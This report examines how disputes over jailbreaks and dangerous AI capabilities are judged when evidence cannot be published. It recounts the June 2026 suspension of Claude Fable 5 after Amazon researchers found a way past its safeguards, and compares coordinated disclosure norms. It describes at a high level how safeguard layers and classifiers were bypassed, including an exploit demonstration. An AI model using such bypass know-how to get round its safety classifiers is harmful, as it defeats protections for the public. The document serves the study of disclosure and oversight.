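# Settling disputes over dangerous AI capabilities when the evidence cannot be published

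## What is in dispute, and why the usual ways of checking fail

Companies that build large AI models try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. Sometimes an outside researcher, another company or a government agency says that these safeguards have failed, or that the model is more dangerous than its maker admits, and the maker disagrees. In most technical fields, whoever made the claim would publish the method so that anyone could try it. Here the method may be exactly what an attacker needs, so people have to judge a claim whose proof most of them cannot see. One such disagreement led to the US government order that took Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, offline in June 2026.

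### Safeguards, jailbreaks and capabilities

Safeguards are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring meant to stop harmful use of a model. Anthropic describes several layers of them for Fable 5. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Access controls limit who can use what, and the company reviews past use for signs of misuse.

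A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, but people disagree about whether a particular prompt has done so. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, a security researcher announced within days of Fable 5's launch that they had broken through its safety controls, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass the classifiers. Both statements could be true, since a prompt can defeat one layer of safeguards without affecting another.

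Getting past a safeguard also doesn't always produce something harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, a buffer it calls a safety margin, so a user can get past the block and obtain only routine defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the kind that worries people most, is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of them.

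All of these claims are about safeguards, whereas a claim about capability concerns the underlying model. Anthropic also released Fable 5's underlying model to a small group of trusted partners, with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. Because Anthropic has already reported this ability, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would show how much of it an ordinary customer can reach, not that it exists. With a less well-studied model, a jailbreak may be the first sign that the model has the ability.

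Measuring a system's safeguards can reveal rather little about how dangerous it is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly downloadable systems with 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. These percentages count answers that break a content standard, but do not measure how much more any of those answers would help an attacker than a search engine would.

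In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why it is easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails might have succeeded if the tester had tried a different approach. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one kind in a published test. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A researcher can therefore prove that a model has a capability with one good demonstration, while a developer who concedes the point has no comparable proof that the model can do nothing worse.

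### Uplift and the baseline

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help someone cause severe harm. Most of the dispute is over whether the help is material. Uplift, also called capability gain, is how much more a person can do with the model than with the baseline of existing tools, models and knowledge.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio:

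U = (performance of a person with the AI) ÷ (performance of the person without it)

The ratio is 1 if the AI adds nothing and 5 if it multiplies performance by five. If the person could not do the task at all without help, the denominator is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which they treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. They also complain that reports of red-teaming, the practice of trying to draw harmful output from a model, rarely include a baseline, so readers learn that the model said something alarming but not what a motivated person could have found without it.

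The answer also depends on who the person is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which some harm becomes feasible. The rungs are the skills, money and materials an actor already has, and AI adds some of the missing ones. A state laboratory starts much higher than a novice. AI that helps someone plan the work may not help them carry it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work itself. People can therefore cite the first result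 to argue that the uplift is large, or the second to argue that it is small.

### Four questions inside one dispute

It helps to split a typical dispute into four questions:

1. Does the finding reproduce?
2. What does it unlock?
3. How far is that beyond the baseline?
4. What response does it justify?

People can agree on the first two and still disagree about the others. Suppose a university team reports that a certain prompt gets a company's model to search a popular file-transfer program for security flaws, which the model should refuse to do. The company runs the prompt twenty times, and it works eighteen times. Both sides examine the output and agree that a moderately skilled person using the jailbroken model finds eleven real flaws in a week.

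The team, the company and a government analyst each get a different ratio, and all three have done the arithmetic correctly. The team says that the same person, with a search engine and the manual, would find two flaws. Eleven divided by two is 5.5, which is above the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect. The company replies that nobody works that way any more. It says the person would find ten of the eleven with a free scanner and an older AI model, so the ratio is 1.1. The government analyst points to the eleventh flaw, which no other tool found, so the ratio for that flaw is infinite.

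The published definitions do not settle who is right, because they differ on whether the baseline includes existing AI. Vaccaro and colleagues have their comparison group work without AI. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines "marginal risk" as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. But it suggests internet access without AI as a possible baseline for uplift studies.

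The company's baseline is probably the better guide to what withdrawing this one model would achieve, because an attacker could switch to the older one. Its serious weakness is that if testers compare each new model only with the last, every increase looks small, and a large total increase never sets off an alarm. Anthropic illustrates how much the baseline's date matters with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw just before then would have given an attacker a great deal, but the same discovery gives nothing today because every scanner detects it.

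Suppose the team gives way and accepts 1.1. It may still want the model withdrawn until the company blocks the prompt, while the company wants to keep it running and repair the classifier next month. The right choice depends on how many people rely on the model, how quickly the company can repair the classifier, how many legitimate requests a stricter classifier would block, and how bad it would be to guess wrong. Further tests of the prompt will not resolve this. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Severity scales are meant to settle in advance which findings call for which response, but in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

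### What open publication normally does

When a researcher publishes a method, people with no stake in the result can run it, and somebody usually finds any mistake. The two sides therefore do not have to trust each other. Outsiders can also try comparisons that neither side thought of or wanted to make. In the invented case, an outsider with a different scanner might quickly find the eleventh flaw and settle the dispute.

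AI safety testing badly needs this correction. Maple and colleagues compared their AI judges with human raters and found that the judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison from the published paper, because the group reserves its attack prompts and code for review by authorised auditors and trusted researchers. That decision is reasonable, but it means that most readers must take the 18.65% figure on trust.

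*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, calls the wider pattern an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, the more a claim matters, the more evidence researchers must disclose. For claims about the safety of the most advanced models, the reverse is often true. Anyone can rerun an ordinary image-recognition test, while a claim that a model gives no significant help with biological weapons may rest on a paragraph of prose. The paper is aimed at developers who say that a model is safe, but others are equally unable to check the claim when a finder or a government says that a model is dangerous and withholds the proof.

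Publishing the evidence would also not be enough to let others check a claim. Most people reach these models through the developer's own servers, and the developer can change the model or its classifiers at any time. Once the developer has blocked a prompt, it will fail for anyone who tries it, whether or not the original claim was sound. The claim can then be checked only if someone has kept a record of the exact version or the developer keeps that version running for testers.

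### Three reasons for secrecy

When one side says "we cannot show you", it may mean any of three things.

Evidence may be unpublishable because it is dangerous to the public. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave this idea its standard name, defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In the disputes discussed here, evidence is hazardous if it proves a claim but would itself help cause the harm if it spread. The word "true" makes Bostrom's definition an awkward fit, because a jailbreak that does not work is not an information hazard, yet whoever receives a report of one has to guard it as if it were until somebody has tested it.

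Bostrom's distinctions also show why removing the dangerous part is harder than it looks. The exact text of a jailbreak is a data hazard, because the risk comes from its specific details. A general description of why it works may be an idea hazard, because a capable reader can fill in the rest. Announcing that a particular model has a particular weakness may be an attention hazard, since it tells attackers where to look, even if every fact in the announcement was already public. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the secret is worth having.

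The second meaning is commercial. A developer does not want competitors to learn how it trains its classifiers or how an unreleased model performs. Bostrom calls this an intellectual property hazard, where a firm risks losing ground to another firm, and distinguishes it from the danger of arming an enemy. Disclosure need not harm anyone outside the business.

The third is government classification. An agency may hold intelligence about what a foreign hacking group is trying to do, or know what its own specialists can already do without AI. Barnett and Thiergart note that the upper limit of what state attackers can do is classified, and that public information supports only limited inferences about it. An outside reviewer therefore cannot see part of the baseline, whether or not the jailbreak itself is dangerous.

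Reasons for withholding a document differ in who would be harmed by a leak and who has the power to release it. A developer can waive its own trade secrets, or show them to a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement. Only a government can declassify information. Nobody can waive a hazard to the public, though a repair may reduce it. These reasons get mixed up because all three can apply to one file, which might contain a working prompt, a description of the classifier it defeated, and an agency's remark about who might use it. A party with a good reason to withhold one page can then withhold the rest of the file too.

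### Who gains from which answer

Secrecy matters more because most of the few people who see the evidence care how the dispute is resolved. The table lists the incentives that come with each position, but having an incentive doesn't prove that someone acts on it.

| Party | What a high severity finding offers | What a low severity finding offers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A reputation for having a very capable model | The model stays on sale, with no costly repair and no awkward precedent |
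| Finder | Credit, publicity, perhaps a payment | Little, unless the finder also depends on the developer |
| Rival | A competitor in trouble | Protection from the same rule when its own model is next |
| Regulator | Grounds for acting, or for having acted | No confrontation, but embarrassment if it has already stepped in |
| Public | Protection, if the danger is real | Continued use of the model, if it is not |

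The public is the only party in the table whose best outcome is a correct answer, and it sees the least evidence.

In June 2026, Anthropic gave the developer's side in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It accepted that someone might have found a narrow jailbreak, denied that the jailbreak gave meaningful uplift, and argued that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A company with a suspended product would say this in any case, but it could still be correct. Anthropic also named a model from OpenAI, a competitor, as having the same level of capability. A rival can therefore become the baseline in a dispute it took no part in.

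Real parties usually belong in more than one row. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive had personally told the US Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Amazon was the finder, an investor in Anthropic and a host of its models. Guessing at its motives does not show whether the jailbreak works or what it adds. One could argue that an investor would not raise such an alarm lightly, or that a company with so many interests had reasons nobody else could see. This is a reason to want a tester with no interest in the answer.

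### The stages of a dispute

A dispute passes through roughly six stages, though not always in this order. In an emergency the decision may come first.

- Report: the finder tells the developer, a government or the world.
- Test: someone reruns the finding and compares the result with a baseline.
- Score: someone rates how serious it is, using stated criteria if there are any.
- Custody: someone holds the hazardous evidence and controls who sees it.
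- Review: an adjudicator, the person or body that rules on the disputed question, reads the evidence and hears the parties.
- Decision: someone with the authority to do so leaves the model alone, orders a repair, restricts access or withdraws it.

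## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

The Fable 5 dispute went through these stages in the wrong order. The US government acted three days after the model's release, and Anthropic published its main test results only when the restrictions ended. Nobody had agreed beforehand who would test such a finding or who would hold the evidence. Most of the public record comes from company statements and what unnamed people told reporters, and these accounts conflict on several points.

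### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. The government knew that the release was coming. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says that Anthropic notified officials several times and that they did not object. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company says that the government helped test Fable 5 and approved it. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, attributes the testing and approval to agencies of the Commerce Department, which later issued the order. It isn't clear whether the government approved the model or only didn't object to its release.

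That same week, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

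Other reports make the approach sound more deliberate. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report, and that at least five other companies called that evening and the next morning. The Financial Times reported that Jassy's conversation took place on Friday. The difference matters somewhat as evidence because a passing remark suggests less alarm at Amazon than a round of urgent calls does.

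An official said the administration spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic said it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. The letter imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

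### The government's case

Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, gave one reason for the order. Dawn reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time.

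Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports a fuller account that David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its AI czar, posted on X the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks called Mythos a cyberweapon, said Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate it as one, and argued that a bypass letting people operate such a weapon could hardly be minor. He was well placed to know this, but his account is second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

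Anonymous officials made larger claims. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, but Axios's sources said that Amazon had reached "portions" of it. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

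An administration official told Axios that the order covered no other company because other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and so were not national security threats. This argument has some merit. If safeguards are all that protect the public from an exceptionally capable model, a gap in them deserves attention even when the first thing it lets through is harmless. But the argument depends on the gap also letting through something worse, and the officials in these reports offered no evidence that it did.

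A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site citing Politico. "Verified" could mean that the agency repeated Amazon's result or that it judged the result dangerous. Only the second would support the order, and it is unclear from the remark which the official meant.

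Officials also objected to how Anthropic behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

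The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. By that account, trust had broken down after Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over an earlier dispute about military use of its models. Sacks denied that the order was connected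 to that dispute, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the episode showed he had been right to throw the company out.

If even some of this is right, Anthropic could have proved that the jailbreak was trivial and still not have got its models back.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that thousands of hours of testing by Anthropic, outside firms and the US and British governments had produced no universal jailbreak. It also said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

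Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". The company was answering a written report that it believed was behind the order, but it could not be certain. If Amazon had not gone to Anthropic first, the company might have had no report to answer.

The statement mentions flaws that Fable 5 identified but omits that, in one case, the model also produced code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June. The company may have thought the detail too minor to mention, but a worried official would have cared about it most, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public had an obvious interest in leaving it out.

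The two sides contradict each other most directly over whether Anthropic refused to act. Sacks says that Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both could be describing the same conversation. Security experts told the Financial Times that such a repair would take weeks, so Anthropic could have met a 90-minute deadline only by withdrawing the model. It left the models running past the deadline, which an official could fairly call a refusal to withdraw. The evidence that it refused to repair them is much weaker, and it built a repair within three weeks.

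Amazon could have cleared up much of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". That is a reason to keep the discussions private, but it doesn't explain why others could not see the research. The research was still unpublished when the podcast Security Conversations devoted a segment to the question during the models' suspension.

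### What Katie Moussouris read

The most detailed outside description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She co-wrote the international standards for reporting and handling software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her view. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

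Moussouris describes the Amazon research in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less capable Anthropic model, on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 would not review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the researchers then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this was exactly what defenders need an AI model to do. She denied that it was a bypass and wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

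Moussouris's description makes it harder to believe that the report showed Mythos's full capabilities. The researchers already knew where the flaws were, whereas Mythos was notable for finding unknown flaws and combining them into whole attacks without help. Kahn (2026) makes this comparison in *‘Fix this code’*, but also points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris is right that the request was defensive, but the answer could still be useful to an attacker, and the government was worried about possible attacks.

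A script that tests whether a repair works may have to trigger the original flaw, so what Moussouris calls a test may be the same code that Anthropic later called an exploit demonstration. She also says that Amazon tried Opus, so Amazon's report may contain its own baseline comparison, made by someone other than Anthropic. She does not say how the models' results compared.

Only one side had chosen Moussouris, so she was not an adjudicator. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and resented the praise she got from Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom President Trump had fired. These objections don't address her technical points, but they show why an expert picked by one party, however well qualified, was unlikely to change the other's mind.

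### Outside support for each side

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 80 signatures on Sunday, 14 June, and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter accepted that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said they are "not uniquely good at these tasks". As Kahn reports, it named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi as capable of similar code reviews.

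The number of signatures is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than it sounds. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading the paper, though Stamos said he had reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*. The others could speak about the baseline, because they use these tools at work and know what the older ones can do, but they had no special knowledge of what Amazon had found.

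Independent support for the government is thinner, and most of it concerns Fable 5's safeguards in general. The most useful evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic published this when it released the model, and Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* says the company acknowledged early progress towards a universal jailbreak. An official who had read that could reasonably suspect that Amazon's narrow finding would lead to a broader jailbreak. But the British result was available before the release, when the government apparently had no objection, and it doesn't show how serious Amazon's technique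 was.

CNAS took neither side. Two weeks after the order, it wrote that the exact severity "remains contested" and blamed the lack of a standing process for assessing it.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks in these models, and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. If she is right about jailbreaks, nobody can meet a demand for a permanent repair. Similar capabilities in other companies' models would help Anthropic if the question is whether Fable 5 was unusual, but they could also be a reason to worry about all of the models.

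### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Monday, 15 June, they met officials at the Commerce Department, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse. It was unclear what would end the dispute. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but a US official told the Financial Times that patching this one jailbreak might be enough.

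The government acted first on Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, and on 26 June let a set of US organisations use it again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Starting with Mythos 5 makes sense if the main concern was who could use the models, because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

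On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while most of Mythos 5's other users were still waiting for access. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". DW, citing a separate letter from Lutnick to the company, reports that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively. In neither statement, as reported, did Lutnick say whether the original finding had been serious.

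### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic published its test results on the day the controls ended. It had tested whether less capable models could find the flaws that Amazon reported. It said many could, and named its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested on the single exploit demonstration produced the same result as Fable 5. These were the same three models plus GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

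Anthropic had also trained a new classifier with the government's help. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers still getting through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure is little guide to how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The classifier also causes more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more.

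The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, ran the last test. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

| Test | Who ran it | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original jailbreak | Amazon | Officials, Anthropic and Moussouris | Several flaws identified and one exploit demonstration |
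| Check of Amazon's findings | NSA | An unnamed White House official | "Verified", with no details |
| Comparison with weaker models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Same flaws found by at least three models, same demonstration by all eight named |
| New classifier against Amazon's technique | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic | Blocked in over 99% of cases |
| Old and new safeguards | CAISI | Anthropic | "Extraordinarily strong" |

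No independent tester published its own result in any of these rows. News sites repeated Anthropic's figures without adding evidence. Infosecurity Magazine attributed the phrase "extraordinarily strong" to CAISI, but the words come from Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. If that summary is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because its own testers admired the safeguards that its order had treated as inadequate.

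The comparison is still good evidence that the demonstration gave an attacker almost nothing beyond what existing AI already offered, because Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 can produce the same one. Anthropic had every reason to want this result, and its post doesn't include the prompts, the outputs or the number of attempts. But the government could easily check the claim, and making a false one to officials who already distrusted the company would have been a foolish risk.

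The comparison cannot show how much further the technique might have gone. Anthropic tested weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report, which by Moussouris's account were known or planted. A task that both weaker and stronger models can complete doesn't reveal what only the stronger ones can do. To find out whether the bypass gave access to what makes Mythos unusual, someone would have to use it on problems that the weaker models fail. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" may well be true of everything in the report, but it doesn't settle whether the technique could expose them on harder problems.

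When the repair's new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic's comparison is right, blocking the technique did very little to protect anyone. Moussouris had said that a repair would only hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she said that this had now happened, since routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She was wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique, but Anthropic's own admission supports her point about the harm to defenders.

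### Which questions anyone settled

The two sides agree on the answer to only the first of the four questions, whether the finding reproduces. Anthropic confirmed the behaviour and, if the White House official is right, so did the NSA.

Anthropic and Moussouris broadly agree about what Amazon's report contains, but that does not settle what the jailbreak unlocks. Officials had spoken of the "full" abilities of Mythos, and nobody has publicly tested whether the technique could reach them. The third question, how far the finding went beyond the baseline, was central to the dispute, and no independent party ever answered it. Anthropic said the finding did not go beyond the baseline at all. The government accepted a fix and lifted the order without saying whether it agreed.

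The fourth question was what response the finding justified. The Commerce Department settled it for Fable 5 alone, by using its authority first to restrict the models and then to release them. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google so that the next case would have a standard. According to one official who spoke to Axios, the administration's position was that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first.

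## Embargoed disclosure: who is told, in what order, and for how long

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about its finding, which is how reporting a software flaw normally begins. Within days the finding had also reached the Treasury Secretary, and nobody had agreed who else should know, how long Anthropic had to respond, or what anyone would publish afterwards. Software security has had customary answers to these questions for decades. Those answers depend on facts about software that are often untrue of a jailbreak, though many people in AI want to copy them.

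### The procedure for software

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing to publish later. A researcher sends a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. The vendor acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and agencies in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The vendor then reproduces the flaw, decides how urgent it is, and writes a fix, which the researcher can check. On an agreed date both sides publish, and users install the fix. The period of secrecy before that date is the embargo.

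A researcher who makes no progress with a vendor can go to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which began this work in 1988. It checks the report and may decline to help, for instance if the flaw is minor. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets a publication date, helps to test the fix, and warns other companies whose products contain the same code. The vendor and the researcher usually see a draft of the public notice a week or two before it is published. CERT/CC decides what goes in its own notice, but the researcher still owns the information and can publish it at any time.

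CERT/CC usually discloses a vulnerability 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It introduced this rule in October 2000 and makes exceptions for such things as attacks already under way or unusually serious threats (CERT/CC, 2000). Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and, if they meet that deadline, allows 30 more for users to install it (Willis, 2025). VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days and no extensions.

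These periods are getting shorter. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, and has given vendors 90 days to deal with them. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* reduces that to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting on 1 January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and tools that find flaws quickly for Anthropic will presumably do the same for others. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* makes the general point that attackers are not bound by embargoes.

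### When the vendor denies the flaw

CERT/CC lists a vendor's denial, along with silence and bad faith, as a reason to publish early. A vendor that denies a real flaw therefore loses the time it would have had to fix it. Publishing early makes sense here because it gives attackers nothing if there is no flaw, and if there is one, users need to know about it and outsiders can run the test to see who was right.

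When Anthropic and a software's maintainers disagree about how severe a flaw is, Anthropic says it will generally defer to the maintainers, unless it has credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw. If the maintainers don't answer within 15 days, it aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. CERT/CC recommends asking a neutral third party when the two sides cannot agree on timing, but a coordinator in that role only gives advice, so the dispute ends when someone publishes.

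A researcher can safely publish a jailbreak only if it is not dangerous, so the stronger the case that it is dangerous, the harder it is to prove in public.

### Several vendors and one embargo

Modern programs share so much code that one flaw often affects many vendors. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposes a formal set of rules for such cases. Vultron gives each participant three linked models, each listing the possible situations and the permitted moves between them. The first tracks the report, which a participant may judge valid or invalid, put off, or close. The second tracks the embargo as people propose, revise and end it. The third tracks the flaw through six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public knows, a working exploit is public, and anyone has seen attacks.

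Six such facts would give 64 combinations if they were independent, but a fix cannot be ready before the vendor knows about the flaw, and users cannot have the fix before it is ready. The first three facts therefore have four possible combinations instead of eight, which leaves 32 in all. Knowing which of the 32 applies helps people decide whether secrecy still has a purpose. For example, secrecy protects little once a working exploit is public.

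In CERT/CC's *Message Types*, part of the Vultron documentation, each participant handles the report separately, but a single embargo covers the whole case. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models. The first company blocks it in a week and wants to publish, the second says it is harmless, and the third needs two more months. If the first company publishes, it exposes the third company's users. The second has no obvious reason to keep quiet about something it considers harmless. Vultron would let everyone see this disagreement clearly, but it doesn't provide anyone to settle it.

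### What is different about a model

A model that runs on its developer's servers is in one respect easier to fix than ordinary software. Users have nothing to install, so they don't need the extra 30 days that Google allows for installing patches.

A fix for a jailbreak may not last. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Google has cited the need for "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, disagree, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer might quickly block one technique without fixing the weakness that makes the next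 one possible. But a software embargo normally ends with a fix, so if nobody can tell when a jailbreak is fixed, it is unclear when the embargo should end.

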